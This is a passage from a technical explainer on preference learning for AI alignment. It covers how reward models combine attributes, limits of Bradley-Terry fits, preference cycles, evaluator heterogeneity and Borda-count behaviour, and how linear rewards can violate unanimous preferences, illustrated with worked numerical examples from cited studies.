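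$$s_3p_1<s_2p_2,\qquad s_1p_3>s_2p_2,\qquad s_2p_3<s_3p_2.$$

The first two of the four inequalities imply $s_1/s_2<s_2/s_3$, and the last two imply the reverse. So no multilinear rule can produce this order, even after an increasing transformation, since that leaves the order unchanged. Although the multilinear family contains every product, it fails here because each attribute must use the same curve in all of its terms. A rule with a separate value for each combination could produce this order.

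By repeating this pattern on larger grids, Kitch and Shah prove that the average squared error of the best possible fit stays above some constant, however many levels or criteria there are. They call this error as bad as random guessing up to a constant factor, but the constant in their proof is only 1/18,432, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.7% of the rating scale. The true worst case may be much larger, since the proof gives only a lower limit. More importantly, collecting more ratings cannot push the error below that limit. In their simulations, linear regression stopped improving after about 400 ratings when the true rule was a product or a minimum.

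Their second result is that, for some rules, every additive rule misranks at least a fixed share of all pairs of answers, even with free curves and any increasing transformation. They construct such a rule from one of the six three-by-three orders that violate double cancellation. The guaranteed share is again small, about 1%, compared with half for a random ranking.

The third result is the most worrying for anyone who interprets weights as values, because a weighted sum can reverse the importance of two criteria when some kinds of answer are rare in the data. Suppose an answer scores 0 if it meets neither criterion, ¼ if it meets only the first, 0 if it meets only the second, and 1 if it meets both. The first criterion matters more, since meeting it adds ¼ when the second is unmet and 1 when the second is met, whereas meeting the second adds 0 when the first is unmet and ¾ when the first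 is met.

Now suppose the data contain no answers that meet only the second criterion. A weighted sum without a constant fits the remaining answers perfectly with weights of ¼ and ¾, so the second criterion appears three times as important as the first. If answers meeting only the second criterion were as common as those meeting only the first and those meeting both, the fitted weights would be ½ and ¼, which is the correct order.

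The same thing can happen with comparisons. If the scores are four times these ratings, an answer that meets only the first criterion wins 73% of the time against one that meets neither, and an answer that meets both wins 95% of the time against one that meets only the first. A Bradley-Terry model with weights of 1 and 3 reproduces these frequencies exactly, so the data would not reveal a problem.

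Imbalance can also make two equally important criteria look unequal. Suppose an answer gets 1 if it meets both criteria and 0 otherwise, which is the minimum rule for yes-or-no criteria. Kitch and Shah's formula for the fitted weights implies that the ratio of the second weight to the first equals the number of answers that meet only the first criterion divided by the number that meet only the second. If answers that meet only the first criterion are three times as common, the second criterion looks three times as important. The weights then reflect how often each kind of failure appears in the training data rather than what the evaluator values.

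All three results are about worst cases. Kitch and Shah show that the errors can occur, using rules and datasets they chose to produce them. They also discuss a 2023 study in which Lane and colleagues concluded from regression weights that evaluators with expertise in only one of two relevant fields gave more weight to novelty than evaluators with expertise in both. Kitch and Shah point out that the opposite could be true, but they do not show that it is.

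### Recovering the weights

Even when a weighted sum is the correct rule, comparisons may not reveal its weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) distinguish predicting which answer someone will prefer from recovering the weights behind the preference. They also distinguish passive learning, in which the learner doesn't control which pairs it receives, from active learning, in which the learner chooses them.

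If evaluators make no errors, passive learning can predict their choices after a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of attributes, but it may never recover the weights. For example, if one answer in every pair is better on all attributes, any set of positive weights predicts every choice correctly, so the choices don't show which of these weights are right. SPA's filter deliberately produces many pairs like this, because it keeps a prompt only if one answer beats all the others on both harmlessness and helpfulness.

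Noise can also help identify the weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, (3,2) beats (1,1) with log-odds of $2w_a+w_c$, and (2,3) beats (1,1) with log-odds of $w_a+2w_c$. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, the win rates are 83% and 80%. An analyst who knew both rates exactly could solve for both weights, even though the favored output in each pair is better on both attributes. Measuring such a small difference takes many repetitions, and the result depends on the noise model being right. The pairs must also vary enough. If accuracy and clarity always rose together by the same amount, the analyst could recover only the sum of their weights.

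But noise can also make prediction harder. Ge and colleagues prove that if the source keeps supplying pairs that are almost tied, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the target error rate falls. They show that learning is efficient again if the pairs are assumed to be reasonably well spread out.

Active learning avoids these difficulties by choosing each question based on the previous answers. Suppose accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity has weight $1-w$. The learner first asks whether one extra point of accuracy is worth more than one extra point of clarity, to find out whether $w$ is above ½. If it is, the learner asks whether one point of accuracy is worth more than three points of clarity, to find out whether $w$ is above ¾. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers locate $w$ to within a thousandth. With $m$ attributes and a target error of $\varepsilon$,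 Ge and colleagues prove that about $m\log(\sqrt m/\varepsilon)$ questions are enough. If the evaluator makes mistakes, the learner repeats each question and uses the majority answer.

Ge and colleagues consider this closer to actual practice than passive learning, because developers often select the pairs for reward models carefully. But their method needs answers with almost any combination of attribute levels, and it is hard to write a text with an accuracy of exactly 3.4 and a clarity of 2.1. On a five-point scale, the available comparisons divide the possible weights into only 12 ranges. No choice of comparisons can narrow these ranges further unless the evaluator makes mistakes and how often they occur is informative.

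The method also assumes a weighted sum. Suppose the evaluator actually uses the minimum, and the learner builds every question from small changes to (5,2). Clarity is the lower mark in all of these answers, so accuracy makes no difference and the search ends with all the weight on clarity. If the learner starts from (2,5) instead, the search ends with all the weight on accuracy. Both searches give a precise result, and the choices within each search are all consistent with a weighted sum.

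## Which preferences can no single score represent?

All the composition rules described so far assign each answer its own value. An evaluator who follows one could value two answers on different days and still know which is better. But in preference learning, evaluators see both answers side by side and may compare them directly, one attribute at a time. Some ways of comparing attributes produce choices that no single score can represent, whatever rule computes it.

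### Comparing attribute by attribute

Suppose three answers have marks for accuracy, clarity and tone, in that order: A = (3,1,2), B = (2,3,1) and C = (1,2,3). An evaluator picks whichever answer has the higher mark on more attributes. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. A score $r$ that represents these preferences would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible.

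This cycle can occur only when the criteria are graded on more than two levels. With yes-or-no criteria, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment, the output that wins on more criteria is also the one with the higher equally weighted sum, so a single score fits the choices.

Amos Tversky described a more general way of comparing in a 1969 paper, *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his additive difference model, an evaluator prefers $x$ to $y$ when

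$$\sum_i \varphi_i\big(u_i(x_i)-u_i(y_i)\big)>0.$$

The curve $u_i$ converts a level of attribute $i$ into a value, as in an additive rule. The difference function $\varphi_i$ then determines how much one answer's lead in that value counts. Larger leads count more, and a lead counts as much for the answer that has it as it counts against the other.

If the marks themselves are the values, A leads B by 1 on accuracy and on tone, and trails by 2 on clarity. If leads count by their square roots, A beats B by 1 − 1.41 + 1 = 0.59. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the preferences form a cycle again. If leads count by their squares, A's total against B is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so A loses and the cycle reverses. If leads count in proportion to size, all three answers tie.

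Tversky proved that, with three or more continuous attributes, the model is transitive only if every difference function is linear. (Transitive means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.) To see why, suppose the evaluator's choices are transitive, including ties. If a certain lead on accuracy exactly offsets a certain lead on tone, chaining two such ties shows that twice the accuracy lead offsets twice the tone lead. The exchange rate between attributes is therefore constant, and we can rescale the attributes so that equal leads offset each other and all attributes share one function $\varphi$.

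If we raise an answer's accuracy by $a$ and lower its tone by $a$, the second answer ties with the original. If we then raise the second answer's clarity by $b$ and lower its tone by a further $b$, the third answer ties with the second. By transitivity, the third answer also ties with the original. Its tone is $a+b$ lower than the original's, so $\varphi(a)+\varphi(b)=\varphi(a+b)$. An increasing function can satisfy this for all $a$ and $b$ only if it is a straight line through zero. The sum then splits into a total for $x$ minus a total for $y$, so the evaluator is using an ordinary additive rule.

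With two attributes, transitivity still requires a constant exchange rate, but the shared function can have any shape. An evaluator can break that requirement quite easily, for example by deciding on accuracy unless the gap is only one point, and then deciding on clarity. If marks are written as (accuracy, clarity), this evaluator prefers (1,3) to (2,2) and (2,2) to (3,1) for clarity, but prefers (3,1) to (1,3) for accuracy. Tversky called this pattern a lexicographic semiorder. It is a lexicographic rule with a tolerance for small differences, which seems a sensible way to use imprecise marks.

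### What a single score implies about choice frequencies

Evaluators are inconsistent, so researchers usually state transitivity in terms of probabilities. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then

$$P(A\succ C)\ \ge\ \max\big(P(A\succ B),\,P(B\succ C)\big).$$

The Bradley-Terry model implies this condition. The score gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Neither gap is negative, so their sum is at least as large as either, and the logistic curve converts a larger gap into a higher probability. If both gaps are 1, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A must beat C 88% of the time. The same argument works for any increasing link function and any way of computing the scores. A violation is therefore evidence against every composition rule, including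 the sum, the product and the minimum.

The argument assumes that the same link function applies to every pair. Suppose A is a copy of B with one typo corrected, and C is a very different answer that is slightly worse than both. The evaluator notices the typo and picks A over B 95% of the time, but picks B over C only 55% of the time and A over C 57% of the time. These choices badly violate strong stochastic transitivity, but a single score can still represent the order if similar answers are easier to compare. They satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that A beat C at least half the time. A cycle in which each answer beats the next more than half the time violates even the weak condition and is much harder to reconcile with a score.

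Similarity causes a different problem when evaluators choose from longer lists. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to longer lists gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding "feline" with the same score cuts the chance of "dog" to a third, even though "feline" is just another word for "cat".

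### Are the cycles just noise?

Noise alone can produce cycles. If an evaluator flips a coin for each pair among three equally good answers, two of the eight possible results are cycles. Even if A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time each, Bradley-Terry predicts a cycle in 22% of cases when the evaluator judges each pair once. These cycles are equally likely in either direction. An evaluator who counts attribute wins would keep producing cycles in the same direction, so repeating the comparisons can distinguish attribute counting from noise.

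Language models' choices in one large study formed fewer cycles than a single score with random noise would produce. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred, collecting 20,000 comparisons per model across 200 films. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of film triples formed a cycle, depending on the model, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in choices simulated from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores.

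This supports the view that a raw count of cycles is poor evidence against a score. But Bradley-Terry noise is a lenient standard here, because Jee and Shaw set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, and three of the eight never changed their answer when a question was repeated. If such a model ranked films by a single score, its choices should contain no cycles. Its cycles must come from something other than random noise, possibly the order in which the prompt listed the two films.

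In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) designed a test with noise and order effects in mind. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. In each task, each model compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders, with random letters as labels.

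Chawla and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that one ordering plus noise explains the choices. They calculated each item's average win rate against all the others, then fitted the non-decreasing curve that best predicted one item's chance of beating another from the gap between their average win rates. They did not assume that the curve was logistic or had any other specific form. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and measured how far the win rates in each set fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, averaged over all triples.

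The real choices fell further short than the simulated ones for every model and task, even with wording and order held fixed. On the car dilemmas, the typical extra shortfall ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. GPT-OSS, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. On city populations, the extra shortfall for Qwen 3.6 35B was only 0.02 points. It is less clear how often violations occur, because the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's rate on city populations as 5.7% of triples in the main text and 42% in an appendix.

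Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model has several internally consistent orderings and draws one at random for each choice. The three answers from the start of this section show how that could produce a cycle. Accuracy ranks them A, B, C; clarity ranks them B, C, A; and tone ranks them C, A, B. An evaluator who picks one attribute at random each time, and follows it alone, will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two thirds of the time each. (Pooling three people who each care about a different attribute gives the same frequencies.)

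To test this idea, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores and its own rate of random guessing, and used it to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

The orderings don't necessarily reflect competing values. Cities have a true order by population, in which Denver is 19th, but DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Multiple orderings also don't explain every violation. On half-lives, OLMo had an excess of 7.7 points, one of the largest in the study, but the mixture model found only one ordering.

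Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ordering, however noisy, can explain the choices, because their null model applies one curve to all pairs. As the example with the typo showed, a single ordering can violate strong stochastic transitivity if some pairs are easier to compare than others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated noise from multiple orderings.

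### Models that drop the single score

A preference model predicts which of two answers will win without first scoring each one. The simplest kind reads both answers together, which lets it represent cycles but makes it slow. Comparing 100 answers takes 4,950 runs, one for each pair, while a reward model needs only 100.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this cost by giving each answer several numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, answer $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and its log-odds of beating answer $j$ are

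$$s(i\succ j)=a_i b_j-a_j b_i.$$

If $b$ is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, the Bradley-Terry model. But if we space three answers evenly around a circle of radius 1, with $a$ and $b$ as their coordinates, each one beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. With enough numbers per answer, the formula can reproduce any table of win rates.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on datasets they had built to contain cycles. In one cycle, honest answers beat truthful ones, truthful answers beat helpful ones, and helpful answers beat honest ones. Their model predicted 100% of choices correctly, and a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A single score can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the highest possible accuracy is 67% if all three are equally common. The Bradley-Terry model came near that limit on three of the four datasets,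 although Zhang and colleagues describe its results as close to random guessing. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, but not that people's preferences contain any.

On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, the new model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Those gains may simply come from its greater flexibility.

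Dropping the score also changes the goal of training, since there is no longer a number to maximise. The usual replacement is a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that evaluators prefer. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to image generators, uses an objective that we can write as

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

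where $y$ comes from $\pi$, $y'$ comes from its opponent $\pi'$, and $\tau$ sets the price of drifting from the original model. Without the penalty, the solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it a Nash equilibrium or von Neumann winner. If A, B and C each beat the next 70% of the time, the solution is to give each of them a third of the time.

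In practice, one model can write all the answers being compared. It writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model compares each with the others, and training makes the winners more likely before the next round. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with a small preference model and with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. With their own training method, the policy trained on the preference model won 48.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 44.2% for the Bradley-Terry version. Its answers were also 20% longer, and its length-adjusted win rate was lower, at 37.7% compared with 42.2%.

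Developers who drop the score can no longer say how good an answer is on its own. They may also get a policy that is good only on average. In the example, a user gets A, B or C at random, and whichever it is, evaluators would prefer a particular one of the others 70% of the time. A model that can fit any table of win rates also gives no information about how attributes combine. It is unclear whether cycles are common enough to justify these losses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which argues for preference models, notes that researchers have long studied whether people have intransitive preferences at all.

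In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) ask people to compare options on each criterion separately. In their example, one driving policy is comfortable, another is fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. If overall win rates averaged, an even mixture of the two would beat the comfortable policy only 45% of the time. But a majority might prefer the mixture to either policy, because it does acceptably on both criteria.

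In the method of Bhatia and colleagues, the designer specifies a target set, the combinations of win rates that count as acceptable. One example requires at least 40% on both comfort and speed, and another requires at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%. The method then finds the mixture of policies whose win rates stay closest to this set against the toughest opponent. They call this mixture the Blackwell winner and prove that suitable target sets can reproduce any weighting of the criteria, while some Blackwell winners match no weighting.

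The target set is a composition rule applied to win rates instead of marks, and the designer imposes it. In a study of simulated driving, 50 people compared five policies on criteria such as predictability and collision risk. The same policy won on overall preference and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. The researchers also chose two target sets in advance, and 41 other people judged the resulting mixtures. One mixture beat the overall winner, with 66% preferring it, but 71% preferred the overall winner to the other mixture. The method can therefore do better than weighting, but only with a good target set, and these comparisons didn't test which set matches how people combine the criteria.

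The mixtures also switched between policies during a ride, so passengers experienced a blend of them. By contrast, a language model that chooses at random between a clear answer and an accurate one gives each user only one of the two.

### Preferences about a whole pattern of decisions

Some preferences are about the mix of answers a model gives. Suppose an evaluator wants half the surgeons in a model's stories to be women. Given two equally good stories, one with a male surgeon and one with a female surgeon, the evaluator has no reason to prefer either without knowing what else the model writes. A reward model trained on such choices will give the two stories about the same score, so a policy that writes only about male surgeons will score about as well as one that writes the mix the evaluator wants.

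Flanigan and Si formalise this by letting a person hold several priorities, each of which ranks decision rules. A decision rule specifies what the system does in every situation. In one of their examples, a system gives out two equally valuable goods, one at a time, each to recipient $a$ or recipient $b$. An egalitarian priority assigns 1 to rules that give each recipient one good and 0 to rules that give both to the same recipient.

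In each comparison, the person chooses who should get the first good. The egalitarian priority favours $a$ by 1 if the second good goes to $b$, and favours $b$ by 1 if the second goes to $a$. The comparison doesn't specify the rest of the rule, so the two cases cancel. Flanigan and Si prove that adding or removing any priority that cancels in this way affects choice frequencies only as a change in the amount of noise would. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal the priority's weight, even if the learning method allows for the possibility that the person holds it.

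The loss can be very large. Suppose someone puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on helping a relative, recipient $a$. Only helping the relative affects their comparisons, so they tend to choose $a$ each time, and the learner infers that the relative should get everything. By the person's own weights, that rule is worth 0.10, while giving each recipient one good is worth 0.95.

Other priorities of this kind do affect comparisons, but misleadingly. Suppose someone wants 55% of the goods to go to $a$ and 45% to $b$, and measures failure by the squared distance from those shares. Choosing $a$ over $b$ for one good reduces the squared distance by 0.6 if the other good goes to $b$, but increases it by 0.4 if the other good goes to $a$. On average, $a$ does better in both comparisons, so a score-based learner again gives $a$ both goods. Flanigan and Si note that such priorities can even produce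 cycles.

One proposal is to ask people to state their priorities directly, in words or through structured questions, and to use the answers to interpret the comparisons. This could correct the 55–45 example. When priorities cancel completely, finding the weight would still require another kind of question, perhaps a choice between two whole sets of stories.

### When people cannot decide

Even when every priority concerns one decision at a time, priorities can conflict. For each choice, Flanigan and Si add up the evidence on the two sides separately:

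$$s^+=\sum_j\omega_j\max(\Delta_j,0),\qquad s^-=\sum_j\omega_j\max(-\Delta_j,0),$$

where $\omega_j$ is the weight of priority $j$ and $\Delta_j$ is how strongly it favours the first option. If the total $s^++s^-$ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference between the two sides is a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they can decide.

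If the threshold for the total is 0.25 and the difference must be at least 25% of the total, evidence of 0.45 against 0.40 means conflict. Evidence of 0.06 against 0.01 means indifference, even though the difference is 0.05 in both cases.

Score-based models are a special case of this framework, as these formulas show. With both thresholds at zero, choices depend only on $s^+-s^-$, which equals $\sum_j\omega_j\Delta_j$. If no priority depends on decisions made elsewhere, each $\Delta_j$ is the first option's value minus the second's, so the weighted sum is a difference between two scores. Conversely, any score can serve as a single priority of this kind. The two descriptions then predict the same choice frequencies and lead to the same recommended decision rule.

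People seem to have trouble making some choices. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which participants chose who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth. After weighing extra years of life against a patient's having a child, one participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

Flanigan and Si tested how forced choices affect learning by simulating people with five priorities who chose between candidates with five features. The learning algorithm used a Bradley-Terry model and selected informative questions. When simulated people could not decide, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority that favoured one candidate, or picked the candidate most like themselves. The resulting errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. For people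 who fell back on their top priority, its learned weight was too high by 0.13 on average, on a scale where all the weights add up to 1.

The learned weights still led to good decisions on average, losing at most 2.6% of the available value, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39%. A developer who checked only average performance would therefore see little sign that the weights misdescribe the person.

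Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. A learner that received only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those choices followed its assumptions exactly. Discarding the undecided cases left an even larger error of 0.34. A report of conflict narrows down the weights much further than a plain choice because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, whereas a choice shows only which side has more support. Having people distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference. Forced choices did better only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided most of the time.

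These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might claim indecision to save effort, and that the benefit could be smaller when the learner cannot choose its questions.

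## Can comparisons pooled from many people reveal how each person combines attributes?

Pooled comparisons usually can't reveal how each person combines attributes, because the choices also depend on how people differ from one another. If a dataset doesn't record who made each choice, very different populations could have produced it.

For example, the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can come from one evaluator who chooses whichever output wins on more attributes. It can also come from the majority choices of three evaluators who each judge by a different attribute and have no cycles of their own. If the single evaluator errs a third of the time, the two cases also produce the same choice frequencies.

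Pooling can also make it look as if people trade off attributes when nobody does. Suppose accuracy and clarity are yes-or-no attributes. Half the evaluators look only at accuracy, half look only at clarity, and each flips a coin when the answers tie on that attribute.

| Comparison (first answer's win rate) | Accuracy half | Clarity half | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate only against neither | 100% | 50% | 75% |
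| Clear only against neither | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both against neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accurate only against clear only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both against accurate only | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both against clear only | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Suppose instead that every evaluator adds the two attributes with equal weights, picks the better answer 75% of the time when it leads by one attribute, and always picks it when it leads by two. The last column would be the same. An analyst who trusted the Bradley-Terry model would notice a problem, because the model predicts 90% in the third row if a lead of one attribute gives 75%. But the analyst could blame the link function as easily as the assumption that all evaluators are alike.

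Even a single win rate is ambiguous. If A beats B 70% of the time, everyone may choose A with a probability of 70%, or 70% of people may always choose A and the rest always B. Or 40% may always choose A while the other 60% can't decide and flip a coin. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe such cases with three numbers. The overall lean $\mu$ is A's share of choices minus B's. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance, across people, of each person's own lean. The undecided share $\alpha$ is how often people would have declined to choose if the interface had let them. Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$, but they allow every combination that satisfies

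$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

With a 70% win rate, $\mu$ is 0.4, so $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 0.84.

### What a reward model learns from the pool

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from pooled choices. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the evaluator's identity and, in data that merges comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, which of the two the evaluator was told to judge. The paper proves that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders answers by their average chance of beating the others.

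At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, since otherwise changing its score would reduce the training penalty. A higher score always gives a higher predicted average, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

Suppose 60% of evaluators judge only by accuracy and 40% only by clarity, and they compare three answers, written as (accuracy, clarity).

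| Answer | Against (3,1) | Against (2,3) | Against (1,2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| (2,3) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| (1,2) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks (2,3) first, although 60% of evaluators prefer (3,1) to both alternatives. It predicts that (2,3) beats (3,1) 58% of the time, but the true rate is 40%. Adding the marks gives the same ranking, with totals of 5, 4 and 3, so the model appears to describe an evaluator who balances accuracy against clarity, although nobody in this population does. If the developer leaves (1,2) out of the data, (3,1) comes first, so the apparent trade-off depends on which other answers people compared.

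The proof assumes that each answer has its own freely adjustable score, that all pairs are equally common, that data are unlimited and that training slightly penalises large scores. Real reward models meet these conditions only loosely. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that Borda count also describes direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

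Anonymous comparisons pooled from many people can't determine even the average of their values. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and mildly prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A few users need that information badly. If 80% of users gain 1 from seeing the other content and the remaining 20% lose 10, showing the grant information is better on average, but the comparisons still favour the other content by 80% to 20%.

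### Looking for types of evaluator

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that an analyst who allows for several types of evaluator can fail to identify how common each type is, even with infinitely many evaluators, if each makes only one comparison. The paper assumes that everyone uses a weighted sum of known features, with logistic noise, and that only the weights differ between people.

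Their counterexample is a population in which half the people have weights $\beta$ and half have exactly the opposite weights. If the answers' features differ by $\Delta$, the pooled win rate is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top\Delta)=\tfrac12$$

for every pair. People who love detail and people who hate it cancel out, and the data look the same as if nobody cared about detail at all.

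Because the logistic curve is symmetric, the data depend only on how many more people hold each set of weights than hold the opposite set. If everyone agrees that more accuracy and more clarity are better, nobody holds opposite weights, and the counterexample doesn't apply. An analyst with enough data could then in principle recover the mix of weights, but only if certain that each person uses a weighted sum and that the noise is logistic. The data don't provide that certainty, and without it the analyst couldn't rule out the second population in the opening example.

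Having people choose among three answers helps detect groups with opposite preferences. Suppose equal numbers of people love and hate detail. A short, a medium and a long answer score −2, 0 and 2 for those who love it, and 2, 0 and −2 for those who hate it. In pairwise comparisons, every answer wins half the time. But when people choose among all three, they pick the medium answer only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length.

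Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues, under which choices pooled from many people determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes weighted sums and logistic noise. It also requires that the answers' features vary freely in every direction, that people's weights are unrelated to which answers they see, and that extreme weights are rare enough.

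In simulations, learning from choices among three instead of pairs helped only modestly. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made one choice. They then trained a separate policy for each type the algorithm found. For the opposite personalities, the best policy predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when it learned from choices among three, compared with 52% and 55% when it learned from pairs. For the remaining personality, pairs did slightly better. Policies trained with the true personality labels were much more accurate, at 71% to 77%.

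### When the reward must be a weighted sum

Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone ranks one answer above another, the preferred answer beats every competitor at least as often, so its average win rate is higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee fails when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. A Bradley-Terry fit can then score an answer above one that every evaluator prefers.

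Their construction has six answers. To illustrate it, we can describe each answer by two features, detail and accuracy, measured from a baseline so that levels can be negative. Of the evaluators, 60% give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 4. The other 40% give detail a weight of −1 and ignore accuracy.

In one example, three answers have (detail, accuracy) values of (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry model fits this pattern best with equally spaced scores. Only detail is equally spaced across the three answers, so it gets all the weight.

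Suppose we add a near-copy of each answer with slightly less detail, at (1.9,1), (0.9,1) and (−0.1,0.05). The last copy is also slightly more accurate than its original at (0,0). Everyone prefers this copy to its original, the larger group for its accuracy and the smaller group for its brevity. But a fit to all 15 pairs gives weights of about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for accuracy, so the copy scores −0.02, below the original's 0.

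These weights also match neither group. They imply that people like detail and care more than twice as much about it as about accuracy, but the larger group cares four times as much about accuracy as about detail, and the smaller group dislikes detail.

Ge and colleagues prove that the same failure can occur with a broad class of training penalties, and with any linear method that uses only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. They also give a method that avoids the failure by filling the ranking from the top, favouring answers that win more majority contests, and allowing only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. Using this method therefore requires finding out where people are unanimous, which takes many judgements of the same pair.

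The restriction matters less for an ordinary reward model, which learns its features during training. It applies fully to methods that fix a list of attribute scores and fit only the weights.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often these failures occur in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They converted each statement into a list of numerical features, fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward and counted the group preferences it reversed. They also note that the original proof contains a wrong weight vector, which is easy to correct; the example above uses weights that work.

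| Features | Statements | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 15% | 37% |
| 100 | 400 | 6% | 29% |
| 150 | 2,000 | 8% | 31% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 768 | 2,000 | 2% | 23% |

More features help because they let a weighted sum produce more rankings. A weighted sum can produce any ranking of the answers if they outnumber the features by at most one and the features have no special alignment. With a few named attributes and thousands of answers, it can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings.

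Some of these reversals were avoidable. Nasipuri and colleagues developed a fitting method that counts reversals more directly, and with 768 features it reversed 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others. With 500 features, though, it reversed 5% of unanimous preferences, compared with 3% for Bradley-Terry. Their Bradley-Terry fit also stopped after at most 100 steps and capped the size of each weight, which may have caused some of its errors.

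Curved reward functions can violate unanimity too. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy proved this in 2026 for rewards built from polynomials of limited degree. Sampling comparisons evenly in every direction of the feature space restores unanimity, but the fitted reward function can still contradict majorities.

### How common are majority cycles?

Majority preferences can also form cycles, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, apart from ties, a single score can represent the majority's choices unless they contain a cycle. They also show that if at least three evaluators each draw a strict ranking at random, with some rankings more likely than others, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as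 the number of answers grows.

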